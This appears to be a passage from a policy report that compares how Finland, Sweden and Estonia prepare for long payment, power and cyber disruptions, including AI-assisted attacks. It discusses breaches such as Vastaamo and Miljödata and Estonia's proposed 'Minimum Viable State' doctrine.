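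Continuity planning starts inside each company. Managers decide which activities must not stop, list what those activities need, and arrange a substitute for anything that could fail. The agency provides tools for this and teaches companies to use them. Plans made separately can still conflict. Suppose a dairy and the hospital next door both plan to run generators on diesel from the same supplier, which owns one lorry. Either plan could work alone, but in a power cut both would need the lorry. The three organisations would find this problem in an afternoon if they rehearsed a power cut together and had to decide who gets the lorry.

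In 2025 the National Emergency Supply Agency's energy programme held five exercises across several sectors, and its logistics programme held one with the Finnish Defence Forces on receiving allied troops. The agency says the energy exercises helped identify dependencies between industries, but it gives only a general description, so outsiders can't tell how many were fixed. Companies in the network have asked for more exercises, which suggests that they find them useful.

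There is stronger evidence on cyber defences, and it is less favourable. In 2025 the agency interviewed a record 140 critical companies and scored them from 1 to 5. The average was 3.09, with some critical sectors below 3, and the agency judged that the companies' abilities had stayed at their 2022 level while cybercrime increased. After the previous survey, it had published *National Emergency Supply Agency's Cyber preparedness of Finnish sectors at a good basic level*. It published the new results as *National Emergency Supply Agency's Cyber security development measures are inadequate*. The main difference between strong and weak companies was how committed their managers were to security. Trade and distribution was one of the two weakest sectors in the earlier survey. It includes supermarkets, whose refrigeration attackers targeted in several countries in autumn 2026.

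### Defence courses and households

Finland's national defence courses bring together mayors, chief executives and heads of associations to learn what the country would expect of them. *Towards Total Defence*, a review by Jones and Maher for the Australian Army, reports that political, business and civic leaders meet for crisis simulations four times a year. Regional courses do the same locally. Exercises go faster when participants already know each other. The benefit is plausible but hard to measure, because a crisis can't be rerun with leaders who have never met.

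The 72 tuntia ("72 hours") campaign, run by authorities and associations, asks households to keep at least three days of food, water and medicine at home, and to know where to find reliable information and how to cope in a flat that is getting cold. Suomi.fi's *Disruptions in payment systems*, on the government's website for citizens, also recommends keeping enough cash for a few days' essentials and having accounts at two different banks. These are recommendations, and they don't measure how many households have prepared. The agency is revising the three-day advice and plans to publish a new version in February 2027.

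It has also been studying a much longer crisis. The National Emergency Supply Agency's *Ukrainan opit Suomen huoltovarmuudelle* (2026), on lessons from Ukraine, concludes that stockpiles and backup systems alone do not keep a society working for years. People also need to be able to carry on with daily life, and businesses need to be able to keep operating. According to Suomenmaa's *Raportti* (2026), the underlying report warns against directing everything from the capital in a crisis. That fits the Finnish habit of leaving each service to whoever normally runs it.

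### Three days without payments

Finland has published its plans for a long payment or power failure. We can only infer how well those plans would hold up against an AI-assisted attack.

If an attacker used AI to break into a large bank and disable its account system, under the documented plan the bank would respond first, using its own continuity plan. The National Cyber Security Centre would support it, the police would investigate, and a group appointed by the Ministry of Finance would compile a shared overview of the situation for authorities and other financial companies. Customers who had followed the official advice would pay with a card from their other bank or with cash.

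If the failure is prolonged, the authorities can move the bank's customers to a national emergency account system. Customers could then make domestic transfers, receive money, pay by debit card and withdraw cash from certain machines, according to the Bank of Finland's *Securing daily payments*. This works only if the bank has regularly sent its customers' account details to the Financial Stability Authority. A separate backup lets Finnish banks pay each other if the usual European systems are down.

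Judging from its design, the emergency system could fall short in several ways. The official guidance describes a long disruption as one of several days, so a three-day failure might be nearly over before the emergency accounts opened. The published account covers the customers of one troubled bank, but cheap, automated attacks make it easier to hit several at once. An attacker who quietly altered balances for weeks before shutting the bank down might also have corrupted the copies that the emergency system relies on.

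A shop's card terminal can lose its connection even when every bank is working normally. Terminals can accept payments offline if set up to do so. Finance Finland (2026), the financial industry's association, recommends backup payment by physical card and by phone for groceries, medicines and fuel. Reuters' *Exclusive-Nordics and Estonia plan offline card payment back-up if internet cut* (2025) reported that five countries, including Finland, planned to introduce offline card payments. Finance Finland wants companies to solve the problem through the rules of the international card schemes, which it considers faster than national law, partly because some of the payment chain lies abroad.

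According to an article in the Bank of Finland Bulletin, preparedness for everyday shopping "remains weak" because cash has long been the only alternative to cards. Yet the central bank's *‘Home emergency kit’ for payments* tells households that the financial sector and the authorities are well prepared. Both may be right, since a bank can have excellent backups and its customers can still be unable to pay by card in a shop.

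### Three days without electricity

A power failure is worse, because payments, phones and water pumps all need electricity. The national grid operator, Fingrid, and the local network companies would reroute power and repair what they could. If there were not enough electricity, they would cut off areas in turn for short periods. In a declared emergency the state could limit consumption or reserve electricity for essential uses. Organisations with generators would run them, and the fuel stockpile could resupply them.

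Rotating power cuts spread a shortage across users, but they would probably do little against an attacker who had broken the systems that control the grid, since engineers would first have to regain control or operate equipment by hand. A five-month stock of oil products helps only if someone can pump and deliver it, and filling stations need electricity. The agency's project to keep a network of shops and filling stations open in a crisis includes emergency generators, but in 2026 that was a trial in one region, Kymenlaakso in the southeast.

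Elsewhere, a reasonable guess is that the first day would be inconvenient and the third dangerous for people who depend on home care or electrical medical equipment. Prepared households would be running out of supplies just as the power was due back. If the outage lasted a fourth day, many of them would have to rely on a municipality that had also been without power since the start. Much would depend on whether the attackers could regain access after engineers restored the system, which stored diesel would not prevent.

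### Vastaamo and Helsinki

Finland's two best-known data breaches didn't interrupt any supplies. In one, an extortionist copied the records of about 33,000 patients of Vastaamo, a private psychotherapy company. In October 2020 he demanded money from the company and then from the patients themselves, and some of the records appeared online. The Data Protection Ombudsman's office concluded that the attacker had most likely got in through a patient database that the company had left exposed to the internet for more than a year, with no password on its administrator account. It also found that Vastaamo must have known of a breach by March 2019 and had failed to report it. In December 2021 the office fined the company, which was by then bankrupt, €608,000.

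Helsinki's breach involved a public authority, the kind of organisation that comprehensive security is supposed to cover best. On 30 April 2024 the city discovered an intruder in the network of its education division. It first estimated that the breach affected more than 80,000 pupils and their guardians, as well as city staff. The intruder had come in through a remote-access server with a known flaw, for which the city hadn't installed the available patch. The Safety Investigation Authority traced the break-in to neglected equipment and to gaps in how the city divided responsibility for maintaining it.

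Neither attack needed a zero-day or a frontier model. AI would make such attacks easier, because searching the internet for databases without passwords and unpatched servers is tedious work that software does well. Access to the best model wouldn't have protected either organisation, because someone still had to set a password and install an update.

Supply planning didn't prevent this because it aims to keep services available, and Vastaamo's therapists could go on seeing patients while a stranger had the records. Unlike spoiled grain, which a country can replace from a warehouse, a therapist's notes can't be made secret again. Because remedies afterwards do so little, nearly everything has to happen at what Bernardi and colleagues call the defence stage, before the data leaves. The pools probably didn't include Vastaamo either. They bring together companies whose failure would interrupt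 supplies, and a mid-sized chain of therapy clinics is unlikely to qualify, even though losing its files could do a lot of harm.

Making everyone responsible for their own preparedness also has a weakness, because it depends on managers taking the job seriously. If they don't, the failure may go unnoticed until the data is for sale, even with a stronger neighbour, a good exercise programme and a well-run ministry. Data protection law already applied to both organisations, but investigators arrived after the damage was done.

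### Where AI comes into the plans

Finland mostly treats AI as something that changes existing threats, and none of the 56 tasks in its security strategy has AI in its title. The head of the supply agency writes in its 2025 review that growing dependence on AI and automation makes society both more efficient and more vulnerable. The chair of the agency's advisory council, who runs the telecoms company Elisa, hopes AI will help predict failures and manage incidents. Juha Ilkka, who leads the agency's digital security programme, mentions AI among the technologies developing in the background but says the priorities remain largely the same.

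Finland's clearest measure that explicitly concerns AI is military. On 30 June 2026, its defence ministry, the Estonian Defence Forces and NestAI, a European defence AI company, signed a letter of intent to share knowledge and develop and train together. According to the Finnish Defence Forces' *Finland and Estonia Launch Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development* (2026), the letter contains no financial commitments. On the civilian side, the supply agency publishes overviews of the information environment. The October overview described it as calm overall but reported increasing use of manipulated images in online discussions. The agency has also paid to extend Havaro, a national system for detecting serious breaches, to cloud services. That would help against AI-assisted intruders, though Finland didn't build it specifically for them.

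Keeping the same priorities is defensible, since a separate AI plan could easily take staff away from patching, backups and exercises. The three-year gap between the agency's surveys of critical companies' cyber defences, in 2022 and 2025, is harder to defend. Open-weight models are at most a year behind the best closed ones, so several new capabilities could spread between surveys.

### Does it only work in Finland?

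Finland has a 1,340-kilometre border with Russia and was invaded by the Soviet Union in 1939. All medically fit men serve for six to twelve months and then stay in the reserve until age 60. Paasonen and Widlund link the development of the Finnish model to the country's location, and Jones and Maher regard public trust and a shared sense of duty as perhaps its most important element. If they are right, a country without that history could gain very little from copying Finland's organisational structure.

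Some parts of the Finnish system seem easier to copy than others. A grain reserve needs money, warehouses and someone to rotate the stock. A fee on electricity bills doesn't depend on conscription. Emergency bank accounts need a law and regular data from the banks. The pools are harder to copy because companies have to tell competitors about their weaknesses and trust that neither the competitors nor the state will use the information against them. The pools also have to comply with competition law, an issue examined in the agency's 2025 review of the network. That review compared Finland with six other countries and described its cooperation between companies and the state as exceptional in scope and quality. The agency commissioned the review of its own network, so the praise deserves some caution, but foreign governments continue to visit to see how the system works.

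Conscription probably helps most with sustaining the will to endure a long crisis and with finding people who are used to working under orders. It seems unlikely to help a city notice an unpatched server. A long-recognised threat can also lead a country to prepare too narrowly. Finns have good reasons to watch Russia, but the Vastaamo extortionist was a criminal after money, and an unskilled attacker could have exploited the same weakness.

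The cyber survey is the best evidence that culture does not fully explain Finland's resilience. The average cyber score of Finland's critical companies did not change between 2022 and 2025, even though the country had high trust and conscription, had just joined NATO, and had a neighbour, Russia, waging a full-scale war in Ukraine. The companies that did better had managers who made security a priority, which boards can also demand in countries that have never bordered Russia.

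## Sweden: total defence rebuilt after the Cold War

Unlike Finland, Sweden has had to rebuild its total defence, so it is probably the better guide for a country that starts with very little.

During the Cold War the Swedish state could call up most adult men, and it kept stocks of food, fuel and medicine in case of a blockade. In the 1950s the same system came to include psychological defence, the Swedish term for identifying and countering foreign attempts to mislead the population or weaken its will to defend itself. An official inquiry argued in 1953 that the front line ran, figuratively, through every citizen's mind.

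After the Cold War, Swedish governments sold off emergency stocks, stopped building shelters in 2002, closed the psychological defence board at the end of 2008 and suspended conscription in 2010. Defence spending fell from more than 2 percent of GDP to about 1 percent. The cuts saved money for some twenty years, but stockpiles and the people who know how to run them take years to replace.

### Rebuilding and its cost

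Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 prompted Sweden to rebuild its total defence, according to Ukrinform's *Sweden began rebuilding its total defense system after annexation of Crimea* (2026). The government decided in 2015 to resume total defence planning, but without dedicated funding for the civil side. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Central government management of civil defence expansion* (2025) found that this funding began only in 2018, at a little over SEK 400 million (roughly €40 million) a year. Civil planning picked up speed only in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

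The sums are now much larger. *Anslag 2:4 Krisberedskap Uppföljning 2025* (Myndigheten för civilt försvar, 2026) reports that the main civil defence agency distributed about SEK 2.2 billion in 2025 to public authorities, municipalities, regions, volunteer organisations and researchers. This was only part of civil defence spending. Military spending grew from a higher base. The yearly appropriation for equipment rose from SEK 27.5 billion in 2022 to SEK 60.5 billion in 2025, according to the Swedish Ministry of Defence's *Defence industry strategy for a stronger Sweden* (2025).

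In June 2025 every party in parliament agreed to let the state borrow up to SEK 300 billion for defence between 2026 and 2034. At most 50 billion of that can go to civil defence, according to the cross-party Defence Commission's *Skärpt läge* (Försvarsberedningen, 2026), and the government expects to spend about 30 billion of the civil share on transport. The agreement limits the civil share to physical infrastructure and stocks of food, medicine and fuel, so a municipality can't use the loan to hire someone to install security patches.

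### The duty to serve

Everyone who lives in Sweden has a duty to serve in total defence from the age of 16 until the end of the year in which they turn 70. Some do military service, which Sweden brought back in 2017 and extended to women. Others can receive training for a civilian task, such as emergency rescue or power repair, under a civil duty that the government revived in 2024. In war or serious danger of war, the government can order anyone else in the age group to stay in their ordinary job or do other necessary work.

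The same person may be useful in several of these roles. The Defence Commission wants clearer rules for cases where two organisations have a claim on one person, which happens more often as more organisations assign staff to wartime posts. Computer specialists are an obvious example, since a municipality and the Armed Forces could both be counting on the municipality's only network administrator during a cyberattack.

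Responsibility is spread across many authorities. The most important for AI-enabled threats are these:

| Authority | Main task |
|---|---|
| Civil Defence and Resilience Agency | Coordinate civil defence and crisis preparedness |
| Psychological Defence Agency | Identify and counter foreign influence operations |
| National Cyber Security Centre | Help prevent, detect and handle cyberattacks |
| Security Service | Protect internal security and the democratic system |
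| Armed Forces | Defend Sweden and its allies; counter psychological warfare in wartime |
| Post and Telecom Authority | Keep electronic communications working; coordinate Sweden's supervision of online platforms |
| County boards and municipalities | Plan and coordinate in their own areas |

The Swedish Civil Defence and Resilience Agency was called MSB until January 2026. The new name fits its narrower role, since the government moved the agency's main cybersecurity work to the National Cyber Security Centre that summer. Sweden also groups authorities that work on the same kind of service into twelve preparedness sectors, such as energy, health and financial services.

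The Swedish Civil Defence and Resilience Agency also publishes the brochure *In case of crisis or war*, which went to every household in late 2024. It advises people to prepare to manage at home for at least a week, more than twice as long as Finland currently advises.

The brochure also tells readers that Sweden will never surrender and that any claim that resistance has ended is false. Anyone who remembers this can dismiss a fake video of the prime minister surrendering, however convincing it looks. The rule works because the government has promised never to announce a surrender. It wouldn't help people recognise a fake order to evacuate a town, because a real government might give that order.

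### How the Psychological Defence Agency works

According to Finabel (2025), a European army cooperation body, the prime minister announced a new agency for psychological defence in 2018, and it opened in January 2022. The government set out its wider plan on 28 July 2026 in Försvarsdepartementet's *Nationell strategi för psykologiskt försvar*, Sweden's first national strategy on the subject. The agency leads the coordination of psychological defence in peace and war. Its main target is what Swedes call undue information influence, meaning deliberate attempts to affect what people believe, do or decide in order to cause harm.

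The agency's analysts start by using technical tools to collect and examine public material such as posts, videos and news sites. Intelligence agencies can add secret information about who is behind a campaign. The agency then passes its assessments to the government and the authorities concerned, and can help an organisation under attack to respond. It also trains officials and volunteer groups, and helps the media if they ask. For the September 2026 election, it joined a national network of authorities that protected the vote.

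In 2022 and 2023, accounts abroad spread the claim that Swedish social services were kidnapping Muslim children. Swedes call this the LVU campaign, after the law on taking children into care. Authorities responded by explaining in several languages how the law works. Sweden's Ministry of Defence concludes from the campaign that a small country comes under heavy pressure when several hostile actors spread the same story.

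By 2030 the ministry wants the agency to have better AI tools for detecting campaigns. It also wants the agency to work continuously with the National Cyber Security Centre, because attackers can steal documents and then use them to mislead the public. A third goal is to identify the people responsible for campaigns well enough to freeze their assets. The strategy describes these goals as a desired state and sets few numerical targets, so it will be hard to tell in 2030 whether Sweden has reached them.

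Evidence on MPF's effect is limited. The agency's budget request, *Budgetunderlag 2026–2028* (2025), cites a favourable government assessment of the agency's recent expansion. This is weak evidence because the government was judging its own policy and the agency was asking for more money. Measuring the effect properly would require estimating how many people would have believed a false story if the agency hadn't acted.

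### Where the agency has to stop

The agency counters information influence by foreign actors. Sweden's constitution protects freedom of expression, and the agency has no power to remove posts or punish the people who write them. The EU handles most supervision of the large platforms, with other Swedish authorities taking part. For misleading claims that start in Sweden, the strategy relies on independent journalism and on teaching people to judge sources.

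The LVU campaign shows that domestic debate and foreign influence operations can be hard to tell apart. A parent in Malmö who writes an angry post about losing custody of a child is taking part in Swedish public debate, even if some details are wrong. If a foreign network copies the post and adds a story about state kidnapping, that is the kind of operation the agency exists to counter. Because both may use the same words and photographs, the agency has to establish who is spreading them and why.

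AI makes it harder to tell foreign campaigns from domestic criticism. Clumsy Swedish used to be a useful clue, but language models can now write the language fluently. If the agency waits for proof, the campaign may be over, but acting sooner risks treating a genuine Swedish critic as part of a foreign operation and damaging the free debate the agency is supposed to protect. Försvarsdepartementet acknowledges that internal and external threats are now closely entangled, but still limits the agency's strategy to external ones. Some foreign campaigns will get through as a result, but for a democracy that seems safer than mistaking its own critics for foreign operatives.

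A critic could also object that the agency's second task, strengthening people's will to defend the country, is itself an attempt to change opinions at home. The usual reply would be that the state does this openly, under its own name, so citizens can argue back. There may be little to change anyway, since surveys have long found that about 85 percent of people would take part in civil defence and between 30 and 50 percent would fight at the risk of their lives. But people gave these answers in peacetime, and the ministry itself wants more research on the reasons for them.

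### The AI assignments of 2026

Sweden's first organised response to Claude Mythos Preview came from outside the government. On 23 April, sixteen days after Anthropic announced the model, the national AI centre AI Sweden presented a project with the Army Staff, the National Cyber Security Centre and Näringsvärnet, a business defence network. According to AI Sweden's *New initiative to strengthen Swedish cybersecurity* (2026), the project aimed to find, test and strengthen the systems that were most vulnerable or most important to society. It also aimed to test how quickly Sweden could bring the right specialists together and keep them working towards the same goal.

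The partners held an open online briefing the next day, which suggests that they could at least gather an audience quickly. AI Sweden announced no budget, number of specialists or target time, so outsiders cannot judge whether the mobilisation test succeeded. Such a test is still worth copying, because a list of experts is of little use until someone has called them outside working hours and found out how many can come.

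On 9 July, the government's decision *Uppdrag till Försvarets radioanstalt att samordna och stärka samhällets arbete med cybersäkerhet* (Regeringen, 2026) made the National Cyber Security Centre responsible for coordinating work against AI-driven cyber threats. The centre also became Sweden's contact point for companies that build advanced AI models. Frontier labs can now warn Sweden about flaws through a single office, and Sweden can request access through the same office, though the role doesn't oblige any company to respond.

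The centre had to report orally by 13 November, with proposals that would fit its parent agency's planned budget. This left the public with no written report to read. The timing was also awkward because no new government had taken office since the September election. Regeringskansliet's *Budgetpropositionen för 2027 på fem minuter* (2026) shows that a caretaker government presented the 2027 budget one day before the centre's deadline.

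On 3 September, the government gave a second assignment to the centre's parent agency, the signals-intelligence service FRA, with support from the Armed Forces. *Uppdrag till Försvarets radioanstalt och Försvarsmakten att analysera och påbörja utvecklingen* (Regeringen, 2026) requires FRA to work out how Sweden could use AI in national cyberdefence and to begin a pilot. The government suggested using AI to look for weaknesses at public authorities and essential services, in a form that could later serve many organisations. It pointed to Britain's planned Cyber Shield, which would use partly or fully autonomous AI systems to detect and handle attacks. FRA's interim report was due on 30 October, and its final report is due on 29 January 2027. This work must also fit within existing budgets.

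The clearest public result by early December was a warning about Artex, an open-source tool that connects AI models to hacking software. CERT-SE's *AI-assisterade cyberangrepp och vikten av grundläggande cybersäkerhetsarbete* (2026) summarises the centre's advice on the tool. Several countries had reported its use in attacks on energy, finance and healthcare. The centre warned that looking for known technical traces works less well against such fast attacks, and that organisations may need more staff and must be ready to take drastic decisions at short notice. This advice is sensible, but it is hardest to follow for the organisations with the fewest staff.

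To coordinate others, the centre also needed a legal basis for sharing information. Four agencies ran it jointly from 2020, and it moved into FRA in 2024. In April 2026, the government told parliament that secrecy rules still prevented the participating agencies from exchanging information effectively. *Lagändringar för ett stärkt nationellt cybersäkerhetscenter* (Regeringen, 2026) proposed that, from 15 July, each agency must share the information the others need, unless secrecy interests outweigh that need.

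### When a shared supplier fails

In January 2024 attackers used Akira ransomware, which encrypts files and demands payment to unlock them, against a Swedish data centre belonging to the Finnish-Swedish IT company Tietoevry. The centre's customers included municipalities, shops and a cinema chain. The attack also disabled a payroll and personnel system. The National Government Service Centre, which handles payroll for the state, estimated that the outage affected about 120 state authorities with more than 60,000 employees.

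In August 2025 another attack hit a much smaller company, Miljödata, which sells software for managing sick leave, rehabilitation and workplace injuries. Its customers included most Swedish municipalities, and the attack disrupted about 200 municipalities and regions. The attackers demanded 1.5 bitcoin, then worth under $170,000, and later published stolen data. As at Vastaamo in Finland, backups couldn't undo the leak. Sweden's data protection authority put the number of people affected at more than 1.5 million, roughly one in seven people in the country.

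Both attacks happened before the AI models of 2026 existed, but they show how much an attacker could gain from a single success. Suppose that 200 municipalities each run their own personnel system, and that each has a 2 percent chance (an invented figure) of a serious breach in any year. On average, four will fail each year, and the other 196 could lend them staff. If all 200 use one supplier with the same 2 percent risk, the average is still four a year. But in most years none fail, and about once in 50 years all 200 fail on the same day, so none can lend staff to the others.

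Sharing a supplier can still be reasonable because one company may be able to afford better security than a small municipality. If that halves the risk of a successful attack to 1 percent, the average loss halves too. But an attack that succeeds still does just as much damage, and AI-assisted attackers can easily search for the suppliers with the most customers.

*AI-drivna cyberhot*, which a working group wrote for the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences (IVA) in May and June 2026, advises managers to find out where a single supplier could stop them from delivering an essential service. For the same reason, it advises organisations not to build their defences around an AI model that they can't replace or manage without. The advice is right, but a single municipality can act on it only to a limited extent. If it discovers that it depends on the same company as 200 others, it can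 prepare to work on paper for a few weeks or pay more for an alternative. Somebody at national level has to notice the risk created by so many municipalities depending on one company.

### Ambition and delivery

Sweden's National Audit Office concluded that the government had not managed civil defence effectively enough. Until 2022 most agencies concentrated on their own operations, and in many sectors structured talks with private companies began only towards the end of the audit period. Agencies often didn't know what the government expected of them. Some received funding one year and lost it the next, which makes it hard to hire staff.

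Responsibilities within Sweden's total defence remain unclear. Nordic Defence Sector's *MTFA unclear roles hinder civil defense* reports that the Agency for Total Defence Analysis (MTFA), a state evaluator, considers tension between county boards and national agencies the largest obstacle to total defence. MTFA's *Om skyddet brister* (2026) found that vital civilian sites were not guarded well enough for heightened alert or war, particularly in energy, transport and communications.

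The gap is widest in supplies. Sweden wants society to be able to cope with the serious consequences of a war in Europe for at least three months. By June 2026, after eleven years of rebuilding, it had not yet replaced the supplies it sold. The Defence Commission found that month that work had begun in a few sectors, such as food and healthcare, but that the country still essentially lacked the stocks and contracts to last three months.

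Myndigheten för civilt försvar's *Förmågan inom det civila försvaret 2026* (2026) found improvement in every sector, including better reporting during crises, better communication with the public and closer cooperation with neighbouring countries. The agency also warned that the pace had to increase quickly. Part of the difficulty is that NATO membership and the lessons of the war in Ukraine keep raising the standard, so a sector can improve and still get a worse grade.

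The agency grades each sector on a four-point scale, from good to very deficient, and keeps the grades secret. A decent argument for secrecy is that a list of the weakest sectors would help an attacker. But it also prevents voters from checking what their money has bought, whereas Finland publishes the average cyber score of its critical companies. The Swedish grades are also based on less information than before. With few exceptions, the sectors could not collect information from private companies or municipalities, the two groups at the centre of the Miljödata attack.

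The agency found that public authorities had received both requirements and funding, while private companies had received less of both and often had no commercial reason to prepare. A supplier like Miljödata can therefore hold sensitive data from most of the country's municipalities while being only a marginal part of the system meant to protect them.

The National Audit Office thought the government should have given agencies in every sector specific tasks and the money to carry them out, as it had done for food. The AI assignments of July and September improve on 2015 by setting specific tasks and firm deadlines, but they come with no new money.

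## Estonia: keeping a digital state running under attack

Estonia, with about 1.4 million people, chose to depend on a few shared digital services, whereas hundreds of Swedish municipalities came to depend on one supplier without anyone planning it. Almost everyone in Estonia uses these services to log in, sign contracts, collect prescriptions and file taxes, so the country has had to think hard about what happens when they stop.

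On the night of 26 April 2007, the Estonian government removed a Soviet-era monument, a bronze soldier, from the centre of Tallinn. Within hours, attackers were mounting denial-of-service attacks on Estonian websites, flooding servers with junk requests so that they couldn't answer genuine ones. *Cyber Defence in CEE*, an online overview of defences in Central and Eastern Europe, describes a three-week campaign against ministries, banks, newspapers and broadcasters. Hansabank, one of the largest banks in the Baltic region, was offline for over an hour. The traffic overwhelmed parliament's email servers, and attackers posted forged statements by Estonian officials on several news sites.

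The attackers mostly blocked access to systems without damaging the data inside, but no country had faced a coordinated attack on its government, banks and media at once. New institutions followed. NATO's cyberdefence centre opened in Tallinn in 2008. Estonia had proposed it before the attacks, and the attacks made the case much easier to argue. The Defence League, a volunteer military organisation, set up a cyber unit over the next few years. In 2011 the government created the Information System Authority, known as RIA, which protects state networks and records incidents. The armed forces later added a Cyber Command. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre paper *Estonia* describes the result as total defence that combines civilian and military cyber skills.

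### Separate registers, a copy abroad and volunteers

Estonian agencies exchange data through X-tee, a system dating from 2001 and better known abroad as X-Road. Suppose a parent applies for child benefit and the benefits office needs to confirm who the child's parents are. The office's gateway, a server that handles its outside requests, signs and encrypts the question and sends it straight to the population register's gateway. That gateway checks whether the office may ask for this information and sends back only the answer. Both sides keep a signed, time-stamped record. The office never holds a copy of the whole register, so an intruder in its network can't steal one there.

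X-tee also saves work because each organisation needs only one connection. Linking 100 organisations directly to one another would take 4,950 links, and someone would have to secure each one. However, all organisations on X-tee depend on the certificates and time stamps it uses. RIA's *June in cyberspace* (2026) reports that the time-stamping service was among several public systems disrupted in June 2026.

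Estonia also keeps copies of its most important registers in a "data embassy", a data centre in Luxembourg where a 2017 agreement gives the servers protections similar to an embassy's. If an invasion or a fire destroyed the computers in Tallinn, the state would still have its records of citizenship and home ownership. *Government Resilience in the Digital Age* (Raieste, Rebane and colleagues, 2024) considers how a state might keep functioning even after losing its territory. A copy abroad is much less useful against data theft. Like the copies behind Finland's emergency bank accounts, it could also fail if someone secretly altered the originals before they were copied.

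The Defence League's cyber unit gives the state access to specialists who work elsewhere during the week. They belong to a cyber reserve with experts from RIA and other state IT agencies. RIA's *Cyber Security in Estonia 2025* (2025) describes the reserve as support for organisations that can't cope alone when an incident severely disrupts a critical service. The reserve held a joint exercise in November 2025. As in Sweden, the state and a regular employer may both be counting on the same person, such as a bank's security expert when attackers hit the banks.

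### The doctrine of June 2026

*National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026) turns Estonia's experience into a doctrine that other countries could use. It argues that an AI-assisted attacker loses almost nothing when an attempt fails, whereas a defender has to cover every way in and make few mistakes, because responding to a false alarm might cut off a hospital. A small state that tries to match every attack will run out of people, so the paper advises deciding in advance what must keep working and making sure that a successful attack achieves little.

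Ten people wrote the paper. Four are officials, including the head of RIA, one is a professor at Tallinn University of Technology, and one sits on the supervisory board of the Estonian Internet Foundation. Of the other four, one works at the bank Luminor, one at the bank Swedbank, and two at Nortal, a software company that sells digital systems to governments. The lead author is Nortal's head of public-sector business. Nortal could win contracts from much of what the paper recommends, and RIA could gain some of the proposed powers. The proposals may still be good, but the group's confidence in them is not enough to show that.

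The Estonian Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs presented the paper as a contribution to debate, and the paper has no legal force. Parts of it describe what Estonia already does, so readers can easily mistake the rest for existing practice.

| Policy | Main proposals | What Estonia already had |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Designate the Minimum Viable State | List in law the functions that must not fail; rehearse a fallback for each | A legal category of vital services, such as electricity supply |
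| 2. Harden the trust services | Hold identity, signatures and registers to one top standard | Digital identity, X-tee, the copy in Luxembourg |
| 3. Enforce a security baseline | Compulsory controls; independent audits; power to suspend unsafe systems | A wider Cybersecurity Act, in force since January 2026 |
| 4. Defend at machine speed | Powers granted in advance; a live map of the country's systems | National monitoring and protection against denial of service |
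| 5. Mobilise total cyber defence | One plan for the whole cyber workforce | The cyber reserve and the Defence League's unit |
| 6. Tell the truth first | Disclose serious incidents within 24 hours | A log that shows citizens who looked up their data |

In the doctrine, Raieste and colleagues also treat the systems that a state builds around a frontier AI model as the strategic asset, and the model itself as replaceable. That would be good news for a country without a lab, and it fits the case for widespread use of near-frontier models. Nortal builds such systems, so it has a commercial interest in this view. The claim is more convincing for running a tax office than for finding zero-days, where a better model can find flaws that a worse one misses.

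The paper predicts that AI will help attackers more against some systems than others. A browser maker can test and distribute a fix quickly. Industrial controllers, medical devices and old government software are easy to attack and slow to patch, so attackers keep their advantage much longer there. AI can also help with repairs by reading undocumented code and testing replacements. The paper predicts that this will cut modernisation projects from years to months.

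### What must not stop

The Minimum Viable State, the highest of the doctrine's three tiers, consists of the few functions a country cannot lose even briefly.

| Tier | Examples | Tolerable outage | Proposed standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum Viable State | Population register, national identity, emergency lines, grid control, core payments | Minutes | Continuous independent audit; rehearsed fallback |
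| Regulated essential services | Taxes and benefits, customs, transport, most health care | Hours to days | Compulsory audits; published recovery targets |
| Wider economy | Small firms, municipal back offices, consumer services | Best effort, with limits | Basic security, enforced through procurement, insurance and consumer law |

Suppose one attack takes down the population register, the tax service and the computers of a twelve-person joinery at nine on a Monday morning.

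The register is in the top tier, so its operators have minutes to restore service. Under the doctrine they would switch to a second system that already carries some real traffic, because a backup that nobody has used may not work. Until it takes over, staff who normally look people up in the register would have to rely on what callers tell them. Estonia had a mild version of this in October 2025. RIA's *Cyberspace in 2025* reports that a fault in the register's services disrupted emergency call handling and identity documents. The emergency centres' own information system had failed that July. Staff kept the service going with pen and paper, but callers had to queue, and a delay can be fatal when someone has stopped breathing.

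The tax service can wait, because the tax office could announce by noon that it won't penalize late filing. RIA's *Situation in cyberspace* (2026) for February records that a wrong setting disrupted signing within the tax service for a little over two hours on 16 February 2026, the first day for declaring income. This was well within the tolerance. But the office can't fully restore its service until the register and the national login work, because it has to know who is filing. The order of repair therefore depends on which services need others to work, and the paper recommends that the state keep a list of these dependencies for every top-tier function.

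The state will not send anyone to help the joinery recover. If the owner kept a backup that the attackers couldn't reach, she may be cutting wood to the right measurements again by Wednesday. If not, she could lose her order book. The state helped earlier, by requiring software sellers and public contractors to meet a basic security standard. If it responded to an attack on every joinery as it would to one on a power station, it would soon have no staff left to help the power station. It would have to respond, however, if the same attack hit 5,000 firms.

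A firm's size doesn't determine its tier. In December 2025 attackers encrypted two servers and the backups at an Estonian family medical centre, paralysing its work. The centre was small, but health care belongs in the second tier. The examples also don't make clear where food shops belong, even though attackers heated a refrigerated display case at a Selver store to 50°C in November 2026, according to Daily Baltic's *AI is making cyberattacks easier as Estonia prepares for growing threats* (2026).

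Keeping the top tier short may be the hardest part. A function qualifies only if losing it would, within minutes or hours, directly threaten life, public order, constitutional continuity, the state's authority, financial settlement or trust across the country, and only if no reduced service would do. Raieste and colleagues want the law to cap the list. Yet their examples include court and property registers, and few people would be harmed if a property register were unavailable for a morning. A falsified one would be much worse. The tiers limit only how long a register can be unavailable, and the state may also need a limit on how long it can be wrong.

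The paper proposes a separate defence against false entries. Whoever makes an important entry signs it, and the system adds a short code calculated from the previous entry's contents. Anyone who alters an old entry changes its code, so it no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. An auditor can then find the mismatch and restore the records from before that point. The method detects tampering with existing records, but not a lie that an official entered in the first place.

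### More than one way to prove who you are

The doctrine groups identity, signatures, registers, data exchange, audit logs and hosting into a National Trust Backbone. Other public and private services rely on it, so a bank, for example, doesn't need to build its own system for checking customers' identities. The disadvantage, as Sweden found with its shared suppliers, is that one failure can disrupt many services at once.

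A flaw in the national identity card tested this arrangement in 2017. The card's chip holds a secret key that lets its owner log in and sign documents. Researchers found that many chips generated their keys badly, so someone with enough computing power could work out the secret key from the public one and impersonate the owner. As a precaution, Estonia suspended the certificates on about 750,000 cards, so their owners could not use them online until they updated the certificates.

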